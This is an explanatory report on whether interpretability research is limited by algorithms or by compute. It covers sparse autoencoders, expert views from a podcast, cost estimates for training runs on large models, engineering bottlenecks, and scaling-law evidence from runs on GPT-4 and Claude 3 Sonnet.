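# Is interpretability research limited by algorithms or by compute, and how much should be spent on large training runs?

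## What does it mean to say that interpretability is limited by algorithms or by compute?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. A neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations, using settings learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but the numbers aren't labeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch this report covers, try to work out which numbers represent what and how the network combines them to produce an answer.

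Much interpretability research now consists of training a second network on the internal activity of the network being studied. This training takes computing time, or compute. A laboratory can spend its interpretability budget on larger training runs with existing methods or on people who look for better ones. The field is limited by algorithms if using more compute on the best known methods would add little understanding but a better method would add a lot. It is limited by compute if the known methods would yield much more understanding with more compute.

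### Neurons, directions and the sparse autoencoder

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small models whose activations each held 512 or 1,024 numbers.

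The obvious first approach, reading the list one position at a time as if each position were a neuron with its own function, had some success with image models but mostly failed with language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recalls a "car detector" neuron in an image model that responded when wheel detectors fired below it. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (October 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

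The usual explanation for such jumbled neurons is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more concepts than that has to let their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, so the arrangement is useful only if each concept is rare enough that few of them occur together. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with three neurons, where the first and second firing together might mean cat, the first and third chair, and the second and third bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so there is no gain, but a thousand neurons form 499,500. On this view, researchers should look for features, meaning properties that the network itself represents, rather than study single neurons, and should expect each feature to be a direction involving many neurons.

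A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding those directions. It is a kind of interpreter model, which is a model trained to describe or decompose the internal activity of another model, called the target model. Researchers run a large amount of text through the target model, save the activations, and train the autoencoder to reproduce each one. The encoder turns the activation into a list of numbers called the code, which is usually much longer than the activation and almost all zeros. Each entry belongs to one latent, which is a learned direction together with the unit that switches it on. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the latents that are on, each multiplied by its entry in the code. The number of latents is called the dictionary size.

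In the simple version that Cunningham and colleagues used, let x be the activation, fᵢ the direction of latent i (with length one), bᵢ a learned offset and cᵢ the entry in the code. Then:

- Encoder: cᵢ = max(0, fᵢ·x + bᵢ)
- Decoder: x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

Training minimizes the loss, which consists of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. The penalty applies to every latent in use, and α sets its weight.

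A toy example shows how the two parts conflict. Suppose the target model has two neurons and the autoencoder has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation to explain is (3, 4), and α is 1.

| Code | Rebuilt activation | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

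The first two codes are equally accurate, and the penalty favours the one that explains the activation with a single latent, as the method intends. But the third code scores better than both, although it gets the activation slightly wrong. (Offsets of −4, −4 and −0.5 make the encoder produce exactly this code.) The penalty shrinks the latents below their true strength. Some later designs avoid this. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which the encoder keeps only the K largest entries and there is no penalty. Such a change counts as progress in algorithms because it doesn't need a larger budget.

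Real dictionaries are far bigger. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Less than eight months later, the company's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

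None of this shows what a latent means. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages on which a latent fired and write a description, then predict from the description how strongly the latent would fire on other passages. They scored the latent by how accurate the predictions were. One of their latents fired only on apostrophes, and removing it made the target model less likely to predict an "s" next.

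Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the training loss is a proxy for what they wanted. Low loss tended to go with latents that people could interpret, but they had no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary. They could lower the loss by training larger autoencoders. It is harder to tell whether doing so also improves understanding, and most of the disagreement about large runs is over that question.

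### The exchange between McGrath, Balsam and Labenz

One of the plainest statements that the field is limited by algorithms comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution released on 29 May 2025. The host, Nathan Labenz, spoke with Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam, the chief scientist and chief technology officer of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire was not short of money, having announced a $50 million funding round on 17 April, six weeks earlier, led by Menlo Ventures with Anthropic among the participants (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*).

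Labenz started from the three inputs usually credited for progress in AI (data, compute and algorithms) and proposed that models take the place of data for interpretability. McGrath broadly agreed but wanted more weight on closely observing what models do. He said that "we don't have the transformer but for interpretability". The transformer is the network design behind today's language models, and it matters partly because developers could keep improving models by adding compute. McGrath thought interpretability might lack an equivalent simply because researchers understand models too poorly. He later gave an example of better understanding leading to a new method. Researchers testing for a word's first letter noticed that the latents for a letter failed to activate on some words that start with it, and this led to a new autoencoder design called Matryoshka.

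Labenz asked whether algorithms were more of a bottleneck than compute, and Balsam agreed only "in some sense". He said existing tools were already good enough to be useful to Goodfire's customers, but a full account of what happens in a model would need new techniques and paradigms. He compared a sparse autoencoder to an early microscope. The data fed through the target model is the slide, the loss function is something like the stain, and the dictionary size is the size of the lens. A larger training run mainly makes a larger dictionary possible.

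McGrath was harsher, saying, "We couldn't productively do a single million-dollar training run." He said he would like to spend a million dollars training an interpreter model and feel that he had received a million dollars' worth of information. He added that whether a field can use a run of that size productively is one sign of whether it is bottlenecked on algorithms.

In the same exchange, Labenz suggested that his guests would prefer more researchers to one very big run. Readers could easily credit this view to McGrath, who did not object to it but replied with the remark about the million-dollar run and said nothing directly about hiring.

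He offered no measurements, and nobody on the programme described a million-dollar run that had disappointed. His view is therefore expert judgement, but his company could have paid for such a run, and he had no obvious reason to play down the value of scale to his own investors. Balsam's more modest claim has some independent support. Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods when the user already knows which concept to look for, but they argue that the autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody had specified, such as the qualities of a headline that predict how many people engage with it.

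### Bottlenecks as returns on the next dollar

Let U be the understanding that a laboratory gains, C its spending on compute for the best known methods, and M its spending on the search for better ones. The returns on the next dollar of each kind of spending are ΔU/ΔC and ΔU/ΔM. The laboratory is limited by algorithms if ΔU/ΔC is small and ΔU/ΔM is large, and by compute if ΔU/ΔC is large.

A bottleneck in this sense depends on how much is being spent. Researchers may learn a lot from the first ten thousand dollars of a run and nothing from the last ten thousand. The bottleneck also changes with the methods available, because a better method makes each additional dollar of compute more useful. That is presumably why McGrath wanted a transformer for interpretability. He did not oppose large runs in themselves, and Balsam described Goodfire as working towards a method that could use a lot of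 compute.

McGrath's own test differs a little from this definition, because it requires the whole run to produce a million dollars' worth of information. Someone allocating a budget only needs to know whether the same million would have taught more if spent elsewhere. A run could therefore fail McGrath's test and still be the best option available. A weakness of both versions is that nobody has a unit for U.

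Compute also has uses besides training runs. McGrath distinguished two gaps, one between the target model and the autoencoder's approximation of it, and another between a latent and its label. A bigger run can narrow the first. For the second, he wanted AI systems to do the work he would do himself, such as turning up a latent to see how the output changes or tracing what feeds into that latent. This would also take compute, but for a very large number of small experiments. Someone could therefore accept his view of the million-dollar run and still think the field should use more compute.

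Being unable to obtain compute is a different problem from being unable to use it well. A university group may lack enough chips, which a grant would fix. Goodfire could afford to rent them, but according to McGrath, more hardware would not have helped because the method was not worth running at that size. He said that interpretability was very far from being limited by the literal availability of compute. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that many parts of the field did not need huge computing resources, so even groups that are short of chips have plenty to do. In an intermediate case, a laboratory may have chips and a sound method but lack the software to run it on a very large model. McGrath said that experiments on the biggest models are a question of infrastructure, which is hard to build but makes the work relatively easy once it exists.

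### Whether compute could get there, and how much it would take

Later in The Cognitive Revolution episode, Labenz asked how close the field was to fully reconstructing a model's activity. McGrath separated the question of whether researchers can get there by using more compute from the question of how much compute that would take.

A standard formula for how error falls with compute keeps the two apart:

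error = E + k·C^(−a)

Here C is compute, and E, k and a are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller runs. The first of McGrath's questions is about E, the error that would remain however large the run. If E is well above zero, no amount of compute will bring the error close to zero. The second question is about k and a. Halving the part of the error above E takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute, which is 4 times as much if a is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much if a is 0.1. So the answer to the first question could be yes and the field could still be limited by algorithms in practice, because the necessary runs would be far too expensive.

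McGrath leaned towards no on the first question. He relied on an analysis by Josh Engels and collaborators, in which the curve for sparse autoencoders levelled off short of complete reconstruction. Labenz objected that the scaling formulas for language models also include a constant error that scaling doesn't remove, and that nobody takes this as a reason to stop training them. McGrath replied that the two constants differ in kind. Part of a language model's error is unavoidable because two texts can be identical up to some word and then diverge, so no model can predict the continuation with certainty. An interpreter model receives as input what it must reproduce, and he wanted its reconstruction to be nearly perfect.

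The reply is only partly convincing because, as McGrath himself pointed out, the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to rebuild might be noise that doesn't affect what the target model does. He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had repeated the analysis, and that newer autoencoders might give a different curve, although he doubted it.

Even if the answer to both questions were yes, it would apply only to reconstruction. Balsam pointed out that a wide enough autoencoder would end up with latents for individual examples in its training data, and McGrath pointed out that a property laid out on a circle can use an unlimited number of latents. In both cases, reconstruction error would keep falling without anyone understanding the model better.

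### The case that engineering was the obstacle

Anthropic drew a different lesson from its work on the 512-neuron layer, writing in October 2023 that for the first time it saw the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), published about three weeks after the Claude 3 Sonnet results, expected engineering to be "one of the major bottlenecks" to progress. When the team began on sparse autoencoders, it did not know whether they would work. Each round of experiments raised its confidence, which justified better infrastructure, which in turn allowed larger experiments. The difficulties were largely in software, such as shuffling 100 terabytes of training data. Within eight months, the method was producing latents in a commercial model that responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures,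 although critics had worried that it would never work beyond toy models. Given that record, it is reasonable to remove whatever prevents the next increase in scale. Amodei's figures from 2025 also support scaling up. He wrote that Anthropic had found some 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small one might contain a billion.

Some of this evidence deserves less weight. The 2024 post is a recruitment notice for engineers. Amodei's figure of 30 million roughly matches the size of the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, but they reported that about 65 per cent of its latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves around 12 million in use. Spending on engineering also differs from spending on compute because it goes to salaries, although those engineers would be paid to make larger runs of a known method possible. Anthropic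 was closer to McGrath on one point than their slogans suggest, since it said it waited for an idea to show some success before investing heavily in infrastructure for it.

The two positions also date from different times. According to Astral Codex Ten, hopes were high in 2023, but by 2024 and 2025 researchers were confused again, because techniques that had worked on very simple models were disappointing on real ones. Anthropic first named engineering as the obstacle in the hopeful period, and McGrath spoke after the mood had turned. He was also judging the methods of May 2025, which his company, Goodfire, has since been changing. By 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam was describing features as small subspaces instead of single directions, along with a new type of interpreter model built on that assumption, and Goodfire was working on some of the largest openly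 available models.

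## What does an interpretability training run cost?

At $2 per chip-hour, training a sparse autoencoder with a million latents on one layer of a trillion-parameter model costs roughly $2,000. McGrath's million dollars would pay for about 500 of them. A laboratory that covered every layer, used more latents or tried several settings would run out of money much sooner. The chips are also of little use without software that can handle the data.

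Researchers measure compute in FLOPs or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU, the kind of chip most AI models run on.

### Where the money goes

The first expense is collecting the activations. This cost depends on the size of the target model and the amount of text, not on the size of the dictionary. Reading text takes less computing time than writing it, because a model can process all the tokens of a passage at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company's engineers prepared all the text beforehand so that the target model only had to read it. One pass computes the activations at every layer, so recording a second layer takes more storage but little more computing.

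Saved activations can take up a great deal of storage. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a release of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, required about 20 pebibytes of them (a pebibyte is slightly more than a million gigabytes). Google DeepMind (2025) reported about 110 petabytes for the next release. Researchers can avoid storing activations by feeding them straight into the autoencoder, but then they have to run the target model again for each new experiment.

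Researchers usually train several autoencoders because they don't know in advance how sparse the code should be. *DLM-Scope* (2026) typically trained 36 per target model, one for each combination of six layers and six sparsity settings. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained 90 to compare five designs at six sparsity levels on three models.

Then someone has to label the latents and test the autoencoder. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), researchers spent about 84 GPU-hours training 16 autoencoders on a language model and 500 to 650 testing them. A full set of tests on one autoencoder took two or three hours, but the testing total was high because they also tested copies saved during training, 244 in all.

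Labels can cost even more if they have to be accurate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every "stop" still scored well, because the usual test did little to penalize overly broad descriptions. Using GPT-4 to check for excessive breadth was extremely expensive, so the OpenAI team used a cheaper method that describes each latent by short patterns of words.

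### A formula for the training step

Let d be the activation width (how many numbers each activation contains), n the dictionary size and T the number of training tokens. The encoder and the decoder each have a table of d × n weights. For every token:

- The encoder multiplies each of its weights by a number and adds up the results, which takes about 2 × d × n FLOP.
- The decoder does the same with its own weights, for another 2 × d × n.
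- Training then works backwards through both tables to find how the loss would change with each weight. This takes about twice as much as the two forward steps together, or 8 × d × n.

The sum is 12 × d × n for each token, so the whole run takes:

compute ≈ 12 × d × n × T FLOP

The 12 is slightly too high. The activations are fixed data, so training doesn't need to calculate how the loss would change if they were different, which reduces the 12 to 10. The formula also assumes a dense autoencoder, which does the calculations for every latent, including those that are off. Sparsity allows a much larger reduction. Software still has to run the whole encoder to find out which latents are on, but it can then skip the others, so the compute could fall towards 2 × d × n per token.

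Doubling the dictionary size doubles the cost of training on the same amount of text, but larger dictionaries also need more text. For autoencoders on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed before training stopped helping grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size. The total cost therefore grows roughly as n^1.65, so doubling the dictionary size roughly triples the cost.

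Converting FLOP into GPU-hours requires a speed. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), a study of how best to train language models, assumes 400 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU. A measurement in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire of Goodfire, suggests a lower figure for autoencoders. The run trained a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on activations 2,304 numbers wide. Each step covered 4,096 tokens and took 0.78 seconds on an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP per step, so the GPU performed about 150 trillion useful operations per second. The measured time also includes running the target model and repeating some calculations to save memory, which the formula leaves out but a budget has to include.

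### Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking is an openly available language model with about a trillion parameters, the settings it learned in training. Goodfire recorded the activations of one layer on 3 billion tokens, which came to about 33 terabytes after compression. The model is so large that Goodfire splits it across eight GPUs, and one such group processed 14,000 tokens a second:

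- 3,000,000,000 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 214,000 seconds, or about 60 hours
- 60 hours × 8 GPUs ≈ 480 GPU-hours

With ten groups working at once, the job takes six hours.

Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations but did not give its size. Suppose that it had 1,048,576 latents. Kimi K2's activations are 7,168 numbers wide, which fits the storage figure: at two bytes per number, 3 billion of them fill 43 terabytes before compression. The training cost is then:

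12 × 7,168 × 1,048,576 × 3,000,000,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP

At 150 trillion FLOP per second, this step takes about 500 GPU-hours, almost the same as collecting the activations. Together, the two steps take about 980 GPU-hours.

*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price the run costs about $1,960, and a million dollars buys 500,000 GPU-hours, or about 510 such runs. The price is a round assumption from October 2025, not a 2026 market quote. At $4 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $3,920 and a million dollars buys about 255 of them. If the price stays at $2 but the training step reaches 400 trillion FLOP per second, the number of runs rises to about 750.

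Software quality affects the cost at least as much as the price of chips does. Goodfire estimated that a more naive way of collecting the activations would have occupied the same 80 GPUs for close to a week, or about 13,000 GPU-hours. That would have cost about $27,000, while the method it used needed less than $1,000 of GPU time.

### What would use up a million dollars

The estimates below start from the Kimi K2 example and change one or two things at a time. They round the model's 61 layers down to 60 and assume that one pass over the text supplies activations for all of them.

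| Plan | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, 1 million latents, 3 billion tokens | 980 | $2,000 |
| Six layers at six sparsity settings | 18,500 | $37,000 |
| All layers, one setting | 30,500 | $61,000 |
| One layer, 17 million latents, 18 billion tokens | 51,400 | $103,000 |
| All layers, 17 million latents, 3 billion tokens | 480,000 | $960,000 |
| All layers, 17 million latents, 18 billion tokens | 2.9 million | $5.8 million |

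The 18 billion tokens come from applying the n^0.65 rule to a dictionary 16 times as large. Covering more layers or trying more settings multiplies the cost by a modest, predictable amount, but increasing the dictionary size turns a run that a university group could afford into one that needs a company's budget. A laboratory that wants both large dictionaries and full coverage can easily spend the million.

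Training one interpreter model on many layers at once also takes a lot of compute. Researchers do this to follow a computation through the model, since a latent found at an early layer can then help rebuild the activity of later ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of weights and the basic amount of computation both grow with the square of the number of layers. With 60 layers, there are 1,830 pairs of a layer where a latent starts and a layer it helps rebuild, compared with 60 if each layer has its own autoencoder. Software that skips inactive latents made computation grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, but the team still had to spread the weights over many chips to fit them. The team also started these models from autoencoders already trained on single layers. Even so, it trained models spanning every layer only for the two smallest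 Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

These figures exclude the cost of labeling the latents with descriptions. If each description cost one cent, labeling a million latents would cost $10,000, five times as much as the training run that produced them.

### Real runs, from one dollar upwards

The cheapest useful experiments cost about a dollar. One estimate gives that price for training six autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, at six sparsity settings, on 200 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It includes collecting the activations. An experiment of this size is enough to tell whether a new design such as Matryoshka is worth pursuing. The formula gives about an hour of training for all six at 150 trillion FLOP per second, or $2 excluding the collection of activations, so the one-dollar estimate is slightly low but the right order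 of magnitude.

Published studies usually use a little more compute. Each autoencoder in *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) took about three GPU-hours. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used 116 GPU-hours on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 352 on a slightly smaller one, with the same text and the same ratio of dictionary size to activation width. The formula cannot explain a gap that large. The run on the smaller model used eight GPUs and the other used four, so the most likely explanation is that the software made poor use of the extra GPUs.

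*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a total of 1,000 to 1,200 GPU-hours for the whole study, excluding exploratory runs. (A transcoder is an interpreter model that imitates one step of the target model's computation instead of rebuilding an activation.) Exploratory runs can add a lot of compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates that its whole project used two to three times as much compute as the experiments it lists.

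| Run | Date | Scale | Reported compute | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dollar pilot | Undated | Six autoencoders, 200 million tokens | None | $1 (as estimated) | Type of GPU |
| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | May 2026 | One autoencoder, 123 million tokens | 3 GPU-hours | $6 | |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | May 2026 | One autoencoder, 1.5 billion tokens | 12 GPU-hours | $24 | |
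| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | May 2026 | One autoencoder on each of two models | 116 and 352 GPU-hours | $230 and $700 | |
| Goodfire, Kimi K2 Thinking | Undated | One layer, 3 billion tokens | 480 GPU-hours, for collection only | $960 | Dictionary size, training time, type of GPU |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | October 2026 | Whole study | 1,000–1,200 GPU-hours | $2,000–2,400 | Exploratory runs |
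| *Gemma Scope* | August 2024 | Over 400 autoencoders, 4–16 billion tokens each | Over 20% of GPT-3's training | About $230,000 (estimate) | |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 2024 | 16 million latents, 40 billion tokens | None | Up to $370,000 (estimate) | Activation width, GPU-hours |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | May 2024 | 34 million latents | None | Unknown | Model size, compute |
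| McDougall and colleagues, Gemma 3 | December 2025 | Over 1 trillion weights in total | None | Unknown | Total compute |

The estimate for Gemma Scope assumes that training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and that Google's costs were the same as if it had rented GPUs running at 150 trillion FLOP per second. The estimate for GPT-4 is less certain because it assumes that GPT-4's activations are 12,288 numbers wide, like GPT-3's, and doesn't account for the software that the OpenAI team wrote to skip inactive latents, which could have made the run several times cheaper.

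These figures put every run whose cost outsiders can estimate below a million dollars, even though the Gemma Scope figure covers hundreds of autoencoders. The runs on Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 3 may have cost more. The field therefore has little or no public experience with runs at the scale McGrath described.

### Shuffling and memory

Buying more chips doesn't remove every obstacle. Anthropic described one problem in 2024, which was how to shuffle the training data. Activations from the same document resemble one another, and an autoencoder trained on them in their original order can learn patterns that come only from that order. Shuffling was trivial until the data no longer fit on one GPU. The team then divided the work among many jobs, each of which read the entire dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled result. This was quick to program, but the reading took hours and later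 days. By the time the team worked on the 512-neuron layer, the dataset held 100 billion activations of about a kilobyte each.

The solution was to shuffle in several passes. Each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the second hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, but another pass can divide it further. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, three passes are enough for a petabyte. For Anthropic's 100 terabytes, the old scheme would have needed 1,000 such jobs, which would have read 100 petabytes in total, compared with 300 terabytes for three passes.

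Labelling caused a similar problem. To show people what each of several million latents responds to, Anthropic searched 100 million tokens for the examples that activated it most strongly, plus a random sample of weaker ones. Each latent's examples were scattered across the dataset, so the team had to add a separate pass to sort the activations by latent.

Goodfire's difficulties came from the software that makes large models run fast. It merges tokens from unrelated documents into one batch and cuts long documents into pieces, so the engineers had to track which activation belonged to which token. They also had to copy activations off the GPU without slowing the model down.

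Memory is a harder limit, because an autoencoder that doesn't fit can't be trained. An autoencoder with 1,048,576 latents for Gemma-2-2B has 4.8 billion weights. Training usually also stores a gradient and two running averages of past gradients for each weight. At four bytes per number, the weights and these extra values take up 72 of the roughly 79 gibibytes available on an H100. The latent activations for a batch of 4,096 tokens need another 16 gibibytes, so the run fails for lack of memory.

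chanind-goodfire made it fit by combining two methods. One was quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. The other was to recalculate some intermediate results in small portions instead of keeping them all in memory. Together they brought the peak down to 56.5 gibibytes. Quantization also saved time: with 262,144 latents, it cut memory use by more than half and made training 1.4 times as fast.

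Quantizing the weights from 32 bits to 16 did no measurable harm. With the running averages stored in 8 bits, the autoencoder also passed the standard tests, but its error in rebuilding the unusually large activations at the start of a text was 23 times that of a full-precision one. Rounding each number up or down at random, so that the errors cancel out on average, reduced this to about twice the full-precision error and took 1.6 per cent more time. The first attempt at the project saved no memory because a few small quantities kept at full precision forced the largest table in the calculation to full precision as well. Renting more GPUs would only have hidden this bug.

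The million-latent run lasted 200 steps, which is enough to show that it fits on one GPU but not to measure the dictionary's quality. The quality tests went only up to 524,288 latents. The single-GPU result also doesn't apply directly to the largest models. At Kimi K2's width, a million-latent dictionary has 15 billion weights. Even at six bytes for each weight and its associated numbers, it would need 84 gibibytes, so a laboratory would have to split it across several GPUs.

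### How the cost grows with the size of the model

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field, raises the question of how the cost of covering a whole model grows with the model's size. The formula gives part of the answer. A standard transformer with L layers of width d has about 12 × L × d² parameters, and training it takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each of its D training tokens. Suppose that every layer gets a dictionary r times as large as the activation width. Then L and d cancel out:

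cost of covering every layer ÷ cost of training the model ≈ (r × T) ÷ (6 × D)

Training the autoencoders takes 0.5% of the compute used to train the target model if the dictionaries are 150 times the activation width (about the ratio in the Kimi K2 example), the autoencoders train on 3 billion tokens and the target model trains on 15 trillion. Larger models need more autoencoder compute, but the share stays the same if the dictionary ratio is unchanged and the autoencoders' token count grows in proportion to the target model's.

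It is much less certain that r and T can stay that low. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. The formula already accounts for some of that growth, since a wider model gets a larger dictionary even if r is fixed. But they also found that enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly on larger models, which suggests that r has to rise.

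Gemma Scope is an example of broad coverage. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it used about 15 per cent as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it covers. Its dictionaries were fairly small, with a little over 30 million latents spread across more than 400 autoencoders, or about 75,000 each on average.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them at every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. By the formula, making the dictionaries in the example above 25 times as large, with the number of tokens growing as n^0.65, would take about 200 times as much compute. Covering the model would then take as much compute as training it. For a model as wide as Kimi K2, that means about 27 million latents per layer, fewer than in the largest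 dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for a single layer. They concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms, and suggested dividing dictionaries into sections, only some of which run on any given token, and developing training methods that can learn a rare feature from less text.

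## What has more compute bought so far?

Larger training runs have given researchers autoencoders that reconstruct activations more accurately and contain latents for rarer concepts. The improvement follows smooth curves but slows as runs get larger. With 32 latents active at a time, the curves fitted to two different language models level off with a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the activations still unexplained. If the more recent fit holds far beyond the runs it was based on, a $500,000 run would explain less than four percentage points more of the variation than a $30 run.

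Most of this evidence concerns reconstruction, and only a few tests bear on understanding.

### The runs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained autoencoders of many sizes and found an approximate power law, in which each doubling of compute cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage. OpenAI measured reconstruction error alone, while Anthropic measured the whole training loss, including the sparsity penalty.

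Templeton and colleagues used Anthropic's scaling law to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger dictionary and longer training. As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, and the team used this trend to set the length of its 34-million-latent run. The only accuracy figure it published was that each of its three dictionaries (one, four and 34 million latents) explained at least 65 per cent of the variation, so outsiders can't tell how much the 32-fold increase in size improved reconstruction.

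Gao and colleagues published more detail about their autoencoders on GPT-4, including a formula for the error of a fully trained autoencoder with n latents, of which k are active on each token:

error = e^(−0.50) · k^0.26 · n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + e^(−1.32) · k^(−0.085)

An error of 0.30 means that the autoencoder misses 30 per cent of the variation in the activations. Its explained variance, the share that it reproduces, is then 70 per cent. With 32 active latents the formula becomes:

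error ≈ 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20

| Dictionary size | Error | Part that more latents could remove |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 17 million | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0 |

The largest autoencoder that the OpenAI team trained had 16 million latents, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Going from 17 million latents to a billion would remove about five points of error, but it would take about 850 times as much compute if the requirement keeps growing as n^1.65. The factor of 850 is probably an underestimate, because the exponent holds only while the amount of training text can grow more slowly than the dictionary. Gao and colleagues pointed out that this must eventually stop, or each latent would have almost no data to learn from.

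Better algorithms also got more out of a given amount of compute, at least in 2024, as one would expect if McGrath is right about what limits the field. About 2 per cent of the latents in Anthropic's smallest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents. The OpenAI team found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead when it did nothing to prevent this. It then started each encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever error remains. With both changes, only 7 per cent of the latents in its 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead. The team also found that error fell faster with size when the encoder kept only the k largest entries than when it used the older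 sparsity penalty.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Gao and colleagues warned that comparing reconstruction error across dictionary sizes is "not a fair comparison". People want a language model's predictions, so lower prediction error is a gain in itself. Researchers train an autoencoder for its latents, and reconstruction is only a means of finding good ones. A larger dictionary also makes reconstruction easier, regardless of how good its latents are.

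A larger dictionary makes reconstruction easier because the choice of active latents can convey more information about each activation. Choosing 32 active latents out of 131,072 can convey about 426 bits, while choosing 32 out of 16.8 million can convey about 650 bits, or about 50% more. These figures exclude the information carried by the latents' strengths. Gao and colleagues noted that, at the extreme, an infinitely large dictionary would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent and have no structure worth studying.

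The OpenAI team therefore looked for other signs of quality. It replaced GPT-4's original activation with the rebuilt one and measured how well the model still predicted text. With the 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted about as well as a language model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, but the baseline for that measure is a model with the activation at that layer set to zero. This damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

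The team ran most of its other tests on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model from 2019:

- For 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or identifying a language, it looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer.
- It checked whether short patterns of words could describe when a latent fired.
- It removed latents one at a time and counted how much of the model's vocabulary became more or less likely. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 per cent of the vocabulary, compared with 60 per cent for removing one position of the activation itself.

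Larger dictionaries generally did better on all of these, which is the best evidence from 2024 that more compute did more than reduce error. But the classification test relies on the assumption that the model uses the researchers' 61 categories. Increasing the number of active latents improved the classification and removal results but made the latents harder to describe. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that many latents, especially on GPT-4, still fired on unrelated things, although they thought better techniques and greater scale might fix this.

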